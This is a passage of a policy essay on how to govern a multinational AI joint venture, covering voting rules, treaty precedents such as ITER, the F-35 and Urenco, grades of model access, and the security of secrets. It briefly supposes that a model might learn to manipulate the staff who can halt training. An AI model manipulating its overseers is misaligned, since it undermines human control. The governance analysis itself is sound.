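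If the American share fell by slightly more than that, the United States would lose its veto unless members also raised the threshold. In the 1970s, as the American share fell towards 20%, members raised the majority required for several important decisions from 80% to 85%.

Groups of members can also block a change under this rule. Japan and China together have just over 12% of the votes, so they need only one more large member, such as Germany. Unlike the United States, which can block a change alone, a group needs its members to agree. *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) predicted that the quota review then under way might end in an "agreement to disagree" because of the American position, and the review did end without an increase.

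Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues use a different index for the Fund, one that counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members. Their results imply that nine countries can reach 50% of the votes, but that it takes at least 20 to reach 70% and 44 to reach 85%. At 85%, this index gives the Netherlands the same power as the United States, because both belong to every winning coalition of 44. But the United States can block a decision alone, while the Netherlands, with less than 2% of the votes, cannot. Negotiators should therefore ask separately what a voting rule would let them help pass and what it would let them block.

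### Forethought's two conditions

In MacAskill's summary, a major decision requires two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. His draft treaty omits the founders' condition. How much this difference matters depends on which shares carry votes.

The United States would own 52% of the venture and the other eight founders a combined 15%, for a total of 67%. If every share carried a vote, the founders would exceed the two-thirds needed for a major decision by only a third of a percentage point. An allied founder with as little as 0.5% could then block a major decision unless later members voted for it.

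Companies would not vote, and apparently neither would states in good standing, so the United States would have a larger share of the votes than its 52% of the equity. It could reach the two-thirds threshold alone if the voting shares made up 78% of the equity or less, since 52 is two thirds of 78.

| Who votes besides the founders | Voting shares | American percentage of votes | Extra shares the United States needs for two thirds |
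|---|---|---|---|
| All other shareholders | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| Only countries, which buy the whole 23% | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Only states in good standing; companies buy the 23% | 77 | 67.5% | none |
| Nobody; companies buy the 23% | 67 | 77.6% | none |

Companies would probably not buy the whole 23%, but the venture would begin in much the same position because it would sell those shares in stages. Unless the charter counted unsold shares as votes against, the United States would have two thirds of the votes on the first day. If granted shares carried no votes, the United States would keep its two thirds until other countries had bought more than 11% of the equity. By then the members would probably have chosen the company that builds the AI and set limits on whom the AI may serve. Intelsat avoided this problem by setting its threshold at a fixed margin above the largest member's share.

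In this early period, only the founders' condition would restrain the United States, which would need the agreement of at least five of its eight allies. There are 93 ways to choose five or more allies, so the United States is critical to 93 coalitions. An ally is critical when exactly four of the other seven have agreed, which can happen in 35 ways. The total is 93 + 8 × 35 = 373, so the United States has a Banzhaf index of 25% and each ally has 9.4%. Under the draft treaty, the same shares would give the United States an index of 100% and each ally 0%.

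Any four of the eight allies could block a major decision. Four are intelligence partners and four are chip suppliers, so the United States would need at least one supplier's vote even if all its intelligence partners voted with it. The United States would keep its own veto under either version.

The founders' condition would still matter after other countries bought equity. If China bought 15%, it and the United States could pass a major decision under the draft treaty against the wishes of all eight allies. The missing sentence should therefore matter more to the allies than a few extra percentage points of equity.

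The IMF used a similar double condition for the 2010 reform of its board. According to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017), three fifths of the members, or 113, with 85% of the votes had to accept the amendment. By 21 January 2016, 149 members with 94% of the votes had done so. Without the United States, the other 148 would have had about 77%, which was enough members but too few votes to pass the amendment. In MacAskill's venture, by contrast, the required number of governments would restrain the member with the most votes.

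### Decisions missing from the list

Forethought's draft treaty lists nine kinds of major decision, and starting a training run is not among them. A two-thirds majority must approve a responsible scaling policy, which ties safety measures to a model's capabilities. Within that policy, a simple majority would presumably decide when to train, so the United States could start or continue a run without other members' votes. The draft does not specify whether training could begin if the members never agreed on a policy.

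The list also omits permission for a member to train its own large model, so the United States could apparently approve an American request by simple majority, subject only to the venture's checks on the model. The list does include enforcement of the treaty, which has the odd effect of letting the United States block enforcement against itself.

The draft makes excluding an applicant a major decision, so a country that is willing to invest and follow the rules seems to have a right to join unless two thirds vote to keep it out. If China applied, this would prevent the United States from keeping it out without allied support, at least once the United States no longer had two thirds of the votes.

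### A mutual veto for the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty for halting AI development, would give the United States and China equal votes. Its executive council could act only if both countries agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body below it. Each would have a Banzhaf index of 50%, although China has far less computing power.

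Requiring every member to agree is simple, but it would become harder to operate as the council grew. If each member agreed to a proposal half the time, independently of the others, two members would pass a quarter of proposals, three an eighth, and nine about one in 500. The draft would let the council expand, but it notes that having fewer parties makes the agreement easier to change.

The effect of a deadlock depends on the decision. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so a disagreement between them prevents the run.

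A disagreement about the limits could have the opposite effect. As algorithms improve, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a more capable model, so the limits would have to fall just to hold capability steady. If one country blocked a reduction, the treaty would gradually permit more dangerous models. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Either country could therefore end an emergency restriction by withholding its approval.

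The technical body could also order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities. But since either country can veto the body's decisions, a government could apparently veto a pause in a run on its own territory. To stop the run, its rival would have had to refuse approval before it began.

### The veto in the Baruch Plan

The same question, whether a state should be able to block action against itself, divided the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority with the sole right to research atomic explosives. States that broke the rules would face penalties, but under the UN Charter any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto them.

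In his speech *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Bernard Baruch demanded "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His main reason was that there would be little time to respond to a violation. He warned that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. In July he rejected the American plan, both as a whole and in its separate parts. Time reported that some other delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". American officials also disagreed among themselves about the clause, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office.

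On 31 December the commission approved Baruch's proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The result suggests that Moscow wanted to keep its veto because it could expect to be outvoted in an authority that decided by majority.

The veto may not have been the decisive obstacle. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* presents Soviet documents as evidence that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, may not have thought an agreement possible or desirable.

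The two governments also disagreed about the order of steps. As *The Manhattan Project* explains, the United States wanted to reduce its arsenal in stages, each beginning only after the matching international controls were in force, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban first. Each side preferred the order that would hurt it less if the process broke down. If the process had stalled partway through the American stages, the United States would still have had its bombs after other states had opened their uranium mines to inspectors. A breakdown after a ban would have left the Americans with their bombs destroyed and no inspections in place.

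### What happens when nobody has enough votes

Every supermajority rule needs a default, meaning the outcome if no side reaches the threshold. Suppose members with half the votes want to train a model and the rest think it too dangerous. If starting the run takes two thirds of the votes, it does not begin, but if it is already under way and stopping it takes two thirds, it continues. A veto also favours the default, whether that is delaying a run or continuing one.

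More generally, if *q* is the fraction of votes needed to depart from the default, the default decides whenever support for the run is between 1 − *q* and *q*. The width of this range is

2*q* − 1

If neither side has enough votes to meet the threshold, the default stands. This happens across a 33-percentage-point range of support when the threshold is two thirds, and a 70-point range when it is 85%. At 85%, choosing the default comes close to choosing the policy, so a government that wins a high threshold without checking the default may have protected what it wanted to stop.

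Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of another member at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within twelve hours, and neither of the two countries votes. This default helps the inspector because the accused country needs that many votes to block the inspection. If inspections required majority approval, it would need only enough support to deny the accuser a majority. No country is known to have demanded such an inspection, so the rule is untested in practice.

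Making delay the default for AI training has a drawback if other developers are still racing. MacAskill wants the venture to build a lead of at least a few months so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. If members spent those months arguing over whether to start training, they would have less time to pause later. Delay is much safer when the limits on training also apply to outsiders.

A veto can also be worth money to a member with no safety concerns. The *Blueprint* projects that the leading computing cluster of 2028 will cost $20.6 billion. If its chips last four years, leaving it idle costs about $14 million a day. A member that could delay a training run might ask for a larger dividend or more computing time in exchange for its vote.

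### Rules for each kind of decision

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes rules for a project that the United States would run alone, but a joint venture could adapt many of them. Before a training run, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptably low. The board would need a supermajority to let them proceed. The teams would have to return to the board after the main training, before using the model internally, and whenever they wanted to give it access to more data or systems. A simple majority would be enough for reversible decisions, such as changing a test.

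Any member of the technical staff could halt a run immediately through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the staff's power to halt a run to the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line.

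The next table adapts these ideas to a venture with nine founders. The numbers are illustrative.

| Decision | Who can take it | If members disagree | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a run of a new size | two thirds of votes and six founders | no run | vote within 30 days of the safety case |
| Pause briefly | any staff member, then any founder | the run resumes | one hour for staff, three days for a founder |
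| Stop until a new vote | any four founders | the run resumes after the brief pause | decide during the three days |
| Resume after a stop | two thirds of votes and six founders | the run stays stopped | vote every 30 days |
| Deploy a model | two thirds of votes and six founders | no deployment | vote within 30 days; renew each year |
| Release the weights | two thirds of votes and eight founders | no release | none |

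Four founders can stop a training run because four could have prevented it from starting. If stopping a run required more votes, one that members approved last month, before anyone had seen what the model could do, might continue even though it could not win approval today.

Brief pauses are easier to abuse in a joint venture than in a national project, since an engineer might halt a run because her government wanted a delay. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges the danger of sabotage and suggests that staff could instead request a pause, which others would review quickly. Limiting the number of pauses would help reduce abuse by governments. If each founder could order two three-day pauses a year, the venture would lose at most 54 days, and only if every founder used its full allowance and no pauses overlapped. At $14 million a day for idle chips, each pause would cost $42 million, a tolerable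 price for checking a credible warning.

The 30-day limits force governments to vote openly, but not to agree. If a run cannot go ahead without a decision, opponents lose nothing by letting the deadline pass. The charter could require them to state their objection to the safety case, so that the staff know what evidence might answer it and other members can see whether safety is the real reason.

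A yearly vote on renewing a model's deployment gives members a chance to reconsider, but once people depend on the model, a deadlock could cut off hospitals and tax offices overnight. The charter could allow a transition of several months unless the model itself was dangerous. It should also prevent any member from using safety as an excuse to cut off one country. It could do this by applying any safety restriction to users in every member state, including the one that asked for it.

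Releasing the weights should require the highest threshold because it can't be undone. A venture can restart a paused training run or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that outsiders have copied. Forethought's proposal uses the same threshold for release as for deployment. A higher threshold for release would reduce concern about accidents and theft of the released model's capabilities, but it would also help the leading members keep everyone else dependent on their data centres. A state that wants its own copy should secure that right in the charter rather than rely on a later vote.

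In an emergency, even a vote of four founders could take too long. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts have not ruled out an AI that improves itself within hours or minutes. The venture's director should therefore be able to stop a run, disconnect a model or tighten a limit immediately, provided that the machines can physically carry out the order. The director should not be able to start a run or loosen a limit without a vote. A government is most likely to claim an emergency on the grounds that a rival is about to overtake it, which is when it would most want to skip the safety case.

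## Equal or graded access for members: ITER and the F-35

If a charter gives members their own copy of a model, its drafters have to decide whether every member gets one or only those that paid most. Governments have tried both approaches with expensive technology. ITER is a reactor that seven members are building in southern France to test whether fusing atomic nuclei could supply power on a large scale. All seven have the same rights to what they learn, although Europe pays five times as much as India. The United States and eight partners developed the F-35 combat aircraft together, and countries that paid more received a higher rank in the programme.

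### Unequal payments and equal licences

ITER's members are Euratom, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Euratom, which represents Europe, pays five elevenths of the construction cost, or about 45%, and each of the others pays one eleventh, or about 9%. France, as host state, covers a fifth of the European part, so it pays as much as China or the United States. Once the reactor is running, Europe's share will fall to 34%.

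According to NucNet, ITER's members make nine tenths of their contributions in kind rather than in money. Each member has a domestic agency that orders components from its own industry and ships them to France. The staff a member lends to the project also count toward its contribution. ITER's *Plant Description Document* (2001) based its cost estimate on this arrangement five years before the members signed the treaty.

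The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) ties some rights to payment. Voting weights reflect members' contributions, and the distribution of staff posts loosely does too. But the total budget, the choice of director-general and any change in the cost shares need unanimity, so a member that pays 9% can block them. Rights to knowledge depend on whether a member created the knowledge in the project or brought it to the project, not on how much the member pays.

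| Knowledge | Other members' rights for public fusion research | Other members' rights for commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Created in the project | free, irrevocable licence | licence on terms at least as good as outsiders get |
| Brought to it, not secret | free, irrevocable licence if the reactor needs it | owner must make its best efforts to license it or supply the part |
| Brought to it, secret | owner must make its best efforts to sell a licence or the finished part | the same |

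Licences under the ITER agreement remain valid after a member leaves, which makes it safer for a small member to rely on them. A member can give notice to leave only after the agreement has been in force for ten years, and it still owes its full share of the construction cost. Europe, as host, cannot leave.

Two exceptions limit the members' equal access. The ITER Organization gets a free licence to use a supplier's trade secrets to build, run and repair the reactor, but the other members do not. A member could therefore understand how a magnet works and still be unable to make one. The agreement also does not require anyone to transfer technology in violation of their own export-control laws.

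The exception for secrets would matter far more in an AI venture. Much of a frontier developer's value lies in training methods that it developed before the venture and has never published. If an American company brought in such methods, ITER's rules would let the venture use them free of charge, but Japan or Germany could only ask to buy a licence or the finished product. Allies that want equal access should therefore negotiate over the methods the company brings with it, because a promise to share new inventions might not cover the older methods those inventions depend on.

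### Seven members making one machine

Governments also wanted their own manufacturers to learn by making the parts, so equal access to knowledge did not satisfy them. Each country insisted on making critical components, according to Michel Claessens, a former ITER spokesman quoted in Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, which relays an article from The Economist. Six members share the work on the magnets. Russia, Japan and Europe share the exhaust system, and India and the United States the cooling system.

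One example is the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the fusion reaction. It has nine wedge-shaped sectors, each weighing 440 tonnes, which have to fit together to within a few millimetres. Europe was to make seven and South Korea two, so both developed the skills and tools to make essentially the same object. In 2016 South Korea took over two of Europe's sectors. It delivered its fourth in November 2024. Europe's fifth and last reached the site only in October 2026, sixteen years after work on the European sectors began, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

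Though partly wasteful, the duplication gave the project a second manufacturer when the first fell behind, and the head of Europe's domestic agency says his teams built on what the Koreans had learned. But ITER's managers could not move an order to a better factory on their own, as an ordinary buyer could, because changing who makes what requires the consent of the members concerned.

Some parts also arrived with faults. In late 2021 engineers found leaks in the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the magnets. A report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, attributes the leaks to stress from bending and welding the cooling pipes, combined with chlorine left over from silver plating. ITER decided to replace all 23 kilometres of pipe and lifted out a module it had already installed.

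The first plan had the reactor starting up in 2016. According to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), research is now to begin in 2034, the magnets are to reach full energy in 2036, and experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for high-power fusion, are to start in 2039. *ITER's new project baseline*, from the Polish plasma physics institute IFPiLM, puts the extra cost at €5 billion, a figure still under review at the time, and adds that contributions in kind make a precise total hard to state. Antena 3 cites an American congressional estimate of $32.4 billion in 2023 dollars, up from $18 billion. Under the agreed proportions, Europe's share of the $32.4 billion would be $14.7 billion and each other member's would be $2.9 billion.

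Not all of this is due to contributions in kind. ITER also names the pandemic, the difficulty of building parts that nobody had made before, and overly optimistic plans. In a presentation on the new schedule, Alain Becoulet of ITER lists problems with the regulator as well as late deliveries. The project has since improved without changing how members contribute. ITER (2025) reported that it was slightly ahead of the new schedule and below planned spending. By July 2026 it had installed six of the nine vessel modules, the sixth almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

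### Three levels of partner

The F-35 partners contributed mainly money. In *Joint Strike Fighter Attracts More Partners*, a 2002 Pentagon news story, the department's acquisition chief, Pete Aldridge, described three levels of participation. The first was for "highly active partners" such as Britain.

| Level | Members | Payment towards development | Staff in the programme office, early 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
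| 1 | United Kingdom | about $2 billion | about ten |
| 2 | Italy and the Netherlands | about $1 billion and $800 million | three to five each |
| 3 | Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark | $100 million to $175 million each | one each |

Britain gained at least as much from joining early as from its rank. It joined in the 1990s and helped write the requirements for the aircraft, including the version that lands vertically on small carriers. Level 2 members could press for changes, though with less influence, and Level 3 members mostly got information and a place for a representative in the program office.

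No level came with a fixed share of the work. Companies from partner countries competed for contracts on price and quality, whereas ITER divided its components by negotiation. British companies won enough contracts to make about 15% of each aircraft by value. Partners at every level avoided the development-cost surcharge that other foreign buyers normally pay and had priority over those buyers for deliveries.

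The F-35 ran late and over budget despite competition, so the comparison does not prove that graded partnerships run better. A partner's rank also had little effect on which aircraft it could buy. Norway paid about a sixteenth as much as Britain to join and could order the same aircraft, so Britain's extra money bought influence over the design more than access to the technology.

### What Britain did not get for $2 billion

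Britain wanted to maintain and modify its F-35s without asking Washington. Doing so depends on having the source code for the software that runs almost everything on the aircraft. In March 2006 a British minister told American senators that his country could not buy the F-35 without the technology to operate it independently. Two months later President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced that Britain would have "operational sovereignty" over its aircraft. But in 2009 an American programme official told Reuters that no partner would receive the code.

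Instead, the United States set up a centre at an air base in Florida to write the software updates. Britain and Australia later shared a laboratory there to prepare the data files that the aircraft uses to recognise enemy radars. The two countries can therefore adapt some of what the aircraft does, on American territory and with American tools.

Israel, which was not a partner at any of the three levels, negotiated the right to install its own electronic-warfare equipment. This suggests that independence from the supplier came from political leverage rather than the size of the payment. A government that bought a large share of an AI venture could end up like Britain, with a strong say in the model's purpose but no ability to modify the model.

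### Turkey's removal

Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme shows how little a partner may control when relations break down. bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia* reports that Turkey joined the development programme in 2002 with $175 million and planned to buy 100 aircraft. In 2017 it agreed to buy Russia's S-400 air defence system for about $2.5 billion. The Pentagon feared that Russia could use the S-400 to study how the F-35 looks on radar. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July 2019, and five days later the United States announced Turkey's removal. The United States also rejected a Turkish proposal for a joint technical group on the security question.

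The aircraft were the easiest thing to withhold. Lockheed Martin formally handed over Turkey's first F-35 in Texas in June 2018, but it stayed in the United States for pilot training. Six finished jets are still in storage there. Turkey had paid for some of them, according to a congressional report cited in Straight Arrow News' *Trump to lift Turkey sanctions, but F-35 sale still faces hurdles* (2026). President Erdoğan has said Turkey paid $1.4 billion in total, and the money does not appear to have been refunded.

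Turkey's factories took longer to replace. They made 937 types of part, according to *США сформулировали условия по поставке F-35 Турции* (2026) by ЦАМТО, a Russian arms-trade analysis centre. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said in 2019 that moving the work would cost $500 million to $600 million and that Turkey would lose more than $9 billion in expected orders. Those orders were worth over fifty times Turkey's development payment, although they are revenue rather than profit. American contractors kept buying some Turkish parts until about 2022, when other suppliers could take over. Making parts gave Turkey a few years of work but no way to stay in the programme, because others could make them from the same drawings.

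In December 2019 Congress barred the Pentagon from sending Turkey any F-35, part or technical data. Enikos' *Τουρκικά ΜΜΕ για F-35* (2026) explains that the secretaries of defence and state can waive the ban only after certifying to Congress in writing that Turkey has met its conditions, which depend on whether Turkey still has its Russian S-400 missiles. On 1 December 2026 President Trump said that Turkey had agreed to give up the missiles and would get its jets, but nobody had yet announced who would take the missiles. UNN's *Turkey is ready to get rid of Russian S-400s* (2026) reports that Turkey's defence minister wants the 100 aircraft on the original terms. El Cronista's *F-35 fighter jets* (2026) expects Turkey to return as an ordinary customer.

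Russia, by contrast, is still a member of ITER. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes Russia's membership as an exception to the European Union's sanctions. The stakes are lower, because a research reactor is not a weapon that Russia could turn on its partners. The legal position also differs, because ITER's agreement has rules for withdrawal but none for expulsion. Russia also makes magnets, exhaust parts and panels for the reactor. ITER's director-general says the project could replace any member's contribution, but that finding a substitute can cause delays.

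A state that joins an AI venture would want its membership to be as secure as Russia's in ITER. Its partners, thinking of what it might do with a frontier model, would want the power to remove it, as the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program.

### Valuing chips, power, data and staff

Members of an AI venture would probably contribute partly in kind, as ITER's do, because governments find it easier to spend money at home. If members' rights depend on how much they contribute, someone has to decide what each in-kind contribution is worth.

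ITER's members agreed a value for each component in advance, and a member receives that credit whatever the component costs to make. *Estimated Cost of US Contribution to ITER* (2005) records that the United States first estimated the cost of its share, then 10%, at $513 million. After consulting industry and adding a project office and a reserve for unexpected costs, it raised the estimate to $924 million, before inflation. If credits had followed costs, the United States could have claimed 80% more for the same components.

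A fixed credit removes the reward for overspending, but it creates a reward for cheap work, because a supplier that saves on welding keeps the saving. The venture would need the right to test each delivery and refuse it. It would also need a better way of dealing with time, since computing power gets cheaper every year. A reasonable rule would credit a member with what the venture would otherwise have paid on the day of delivery, for the part of the delivery that works. Suppose a member promises chips worth $10 billion. They arrive a year late, when the price of the same computing power has fallen by 30%, and 90% of them pass the test. The credit would be

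10 × 0.7 × 0.9 = $6.3 billion

Late chips would delay an AI project less than a late reactor component delays ITER. ITER cannot close its vacuum vessel with only eight of its nine sectors, but a training run with 90% of the planned chips takes only about 11% longer, if the chips are interchangeable and in the same place. Members could remove this advantage by each insisting on a national chip design or a data centre at home. The venture should therefore choose the equipment and sites before it divides the costs among members.

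The project needs to value members' electricity at a common price. One gigawatt supplied for a year costs about $350 million at $40 a megawatt-hour and more than $1 billion at $120. If members received credit for their own costs, a country with the more expensive power would get three times as much credit for supplying the same amount.

Data is harder to price. Abecassis and colleagues note that most of the data a frontier model needs is public, and that the expensive part is data that experts have labelled. The venture could credit a member with the cost of commissioning the same labels. But a second set of answers to the same medical questions adds much less than the first, and a member keeps any dataset it supplies.

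Salaries are a poor measure of the value of staff, because a public laboratory in Warsaw may pay a fraction of what a company in San Francisco pays for the same work. The venture could instead give equal credit for the same kind of job, whatever the salary. Even then, the accounts would leave out the know-how that engineers take home, so a government would receive credit for sending its staff to learn.

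### Four grades of access

A member's payment could sensibly determine how much computing time it gets, as with telescope time. But a small payment is a poor reason to give a member a worse model, and security and trust are better ones. The scheme below therefore grades access by what a state could do with it and what the venture could still withhold from that state after a dispute.

| Grade | What the state can do | What the venture can still withhold |
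|---|---|---|
| 1. Interface | send queries to the venture's computers | all use, from one day to the next |
| 2. Private copy | run the model on sealed machines at home, where the venture cannot read its queries | new versions and repairs |
| 3. Weights | run, copy and alter the model, and strip out its safeguards | new versions |
| 4. Training methods | build the next model, given enough chips | chips |

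A private copy comes closest to what F-35 partners have, who hold the aircraft but depend on the United States for updates. A government with the machines in its own building might break the seals and extract the weights, so the venture should grant this grade only to states to which it would also be willing to grant the third. The machines could also be designed to stop running without a new electronic permit every few months, but then a single political decision could again cut the state off from the model.

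The United States could keep Turkey's jets in storage in Texas, but it could not have recalled model weights that Turkey had already copied. Members could share weights with one another without much risk by waiting a fixed period, say eighteen months, until the venture has a stronger model and knows more about what the old one can do. A model that could help someone design a weapon may be too dangerous to share after any delay.

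The final grade of access has the most lasting effect, because nobody can inspect what a state's engineers remember. ITER's members share this kind of knowledge freely, at least where they created it together, because they don't expect one another to use fusion reactors as weapons.

### Access as payment for restraint

Neither precedent works well as it stands for a state that has closed its own programme. Under the F-35's principle, a state that pays no money has no rank. The venture could count the closed programme as a contribution in kind, but it would have to value the programme, which would invite exaggeration. Even a generous valuation might earn the state only staff posts and an earlier place in the queue.

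ITER's principle of equal access to knowledge would give members too much. The venture would have to teach its training methods to a state it was paying to stop training models. That state would be well compensated and better able than before to start again, and the agreement would have to rely entirely on chip limits, enforced by inspections, to prevent it from doing so.

Under Forethought's plan, states in good standing would get restricted use of the models, which in practice probably means the first grade. The venture could easily grant this access and withdraw it. A private copy, the second grade, would be better compensation. Suppose, with invented figures, that current models are worth 10 a year to a state and that an old model loses half its value each year. If the venture cut off the state's access through an interface, the state would lose 30 over three years. With a private copy,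 it would still have 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 = 8.75, most of it in the first year, when it had nothing else.

The copy helps most if the state can find a replacement quickly. If rebuilding its programme took four years, the old model would be of little use by the time a new one was ready. The Netherlands is better protected by its lithography machines, because a rival would need far longer to reproduce them than American contractors needed to replace Turkey's parts. It could therefore accept the first grade with less worry than Britain or India.

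A state without such a product needs protection in the charter. The charter could require the venture to give the state every new version within a set time, unless an independent panel found that the state had broken the agreement. If the venture withheld a version without such a finding, the state's duty of restraint would begin to lapse. Ending that duty all at once would restart the race when relations were at their worst, so the charter might at first let the state train models no more capable than the last version it received.

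## Board seats for rival states and the protection of secrets

A state that depends on the venture for every new model will want a say in what the venture builds next, and the usual way to get one is a seat on the board. But a director needs information to govern, and a director chosen by a rival government will probably pass on what she learns, since reporting home is part of her job. The other owners should assume that her government reads every paper she receives, and decide what to show the board on that basis.

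### What directors need to know

Most of what a thief would want to steal from a frontier laboratory would not help a director decide how to vote. The division below is a suggestion based on the decisions discussed earlier.

| Decision | What directors need | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | its size, cost and purpose; the abilities staff expect; the safety case and any dissent | code, training methods, the mix of data |
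| Judge a model's safety | results of tests for dangerous abilities; accidents; what the testers could not check | the prompts that defeated the safeguards |
| Deploy a model | who will use it and for what; how staff could withdraw it | the weights |
| Oversee security | whether the defences passed an outside test; known breaches | network plans, unrepaired weaknesses |

The middle column still contains secrets. If staff report that the next run will match last year's model with a tenth of the computing power, a rival state's director learns that a large improvement exists, though not how it works, and her government then knows what to look for. The venture could report computing power in broad bands, but the board might then miss a sudden jump in efficiency, one of the things it most needs to notice.

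Weights and training methods also need different kinds of protection. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes requiring two people to authorise access to the company's weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The speed limit works because weights are large files. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a one-terabyte model. A 100-kilobyte description of how to train the model would get out in a tenth of a second, or someone could memorise it. Anthropic's policy at the time did not aim to stop a state that specifically targeted the company, for instance by recruiting an insider.

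### Urenco's two layers of control

Uranium enrichment is a useful test case, because governments have jointly owned plants that could make either reactor fuel or material for bombs. Urenco runs such plants with gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to separate its lighter atoms. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up the company under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. According to Urenco's *Governance*, the British and Dutch governments each own a third, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE share the other third.

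Urenco's board manages the business, while a Joint Committee of the three governments supervises security, exports of the technology and changes of ownership. The committee decides by consensus, so Germany has a veto on these matters although its government owns no shares. For this reason, Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, thought that selling shares to outsiders was unlikely to spread the technology.

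Urenco doesn't hold its own centrifuge designs either. They belong to the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco has owned jointly with a French competitor, now called Orano, since 2006. Hibbs and Rengifo describe the enrichment plants as black boxes, whose operators cannot see the technology inside. There are exceptions for nuclear regulators, who must judge whether a plant is safe, and for the people who assemble the centrifuges. A committee of the three governments and France must make sure that ETC's shareholders get no classified information beyond what safe operation requires. European competition rules also bar Urenco and Orano from using their joint ownership to exchange sensitive commercial information.

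This arrangement lets competitors own a sensitive technology together, but strict security terms can make the shares less attractive. When all the owners were considering a sale in 2013, the Dutch government wanted the three governments to be able to dismiss directors who endangered security and to strip shareholders of their votes. Representatives of the other owners and some interested buyers objected that nobody would want shares on those terms. The shares are still divided in the same thirds. A rival state given a seat in an AI venture on such terms might also doubt the seat's value.

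Urenco's owners are allies, so the company has never had to keep its designs from a hostile government with a seat on its board. But even allies can come to want different things from a shared plant. In July 2026 Britain wanted Urenco's help with military enrichment as well as reactor fuel, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026).

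### How Khan got the designs

The worst known leak from Urenco was to Pakistan, which had no shares in the company and no director on its board. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) recounts that he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, without official clearance but with his employers' consent. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. Late that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate designs for two advanced German centrifuges, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days.

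According to a British government file summarised in *Part 1* (2021), Khan also took documents home to translate, carried a writing pad in the production area and asked colleagues to photograph drawings. He left for Pakistan in December 1975. Laufer writes that Khan took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers, among other things. Pakistan enriched uranium for the first time in April 1978, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge parts to Iran and Libya.

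The British file contains two accounts of his clearance. In one, it covered only the lowest grade of restricted papers, and he saw secret ones through a misunderstanding. In the other, he had clearance for secret work, but nobody asked the Joint Committee to approve him. The Dutch inquiry could not establish beyond doubt that he had deliberately taken or passed on secrets, according to the published version quoted in Kernenergie in Nederland. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but he won an appeal two years later because he had not received a proper summons.

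The partners' existing rules let nationals of a fourth country see confidential information only with the Joint Committee's express agreement, as the British minister Norman Lamont explained in a debate recorded in Hansard (1979). This should have stopped Khan, but the Dutch never sought that agreement for him and did not report the breach until long afterwards. Each government was responsible for applying the common rules on its own territory, so its partners depended on its diligence. The partners later agreed that each country's security authorities would report regularly to the committee.

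An invented example shows why staff may be a greater risk than directors. Suppose each person with access to a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of everyone else. With *n* people, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is 2% for a board of 20 and 39% for a staff of 500. A rival's director is a special case, because she is almost certain to pass on what she knows, but the board can decide in advance what she learns. The project still needs engineers who know how to train the model. According to Hausenloy and colleagues, MAGIC would reduce the risk of leaks by dividing research into compartments, checking scientists' backgrounds and monitoring their lives outside work. It would also bar them from similar AI projects after they left.

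Khan's case also shows why owners need to hear about a breach quickly. Tam Dalyell, the member of parliament who had called the debate, argued that Britain might have understood sooner why Pakistan was buying high-frequency inverters, which control centrifuge motors, if it had been warned earlier. But if rival states sit on the board, a report to every owner could warn the thief. The charter could send first reports to a small security committee that excluded any member under suspicion, and set a deadline for telling the other owners. Without a deadline, the committee could cite an ongoing investigation as a reason to keep withholding the report. In Khan's case, American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him because they wanted to keep watching him.

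### Angarsk's shares without technology

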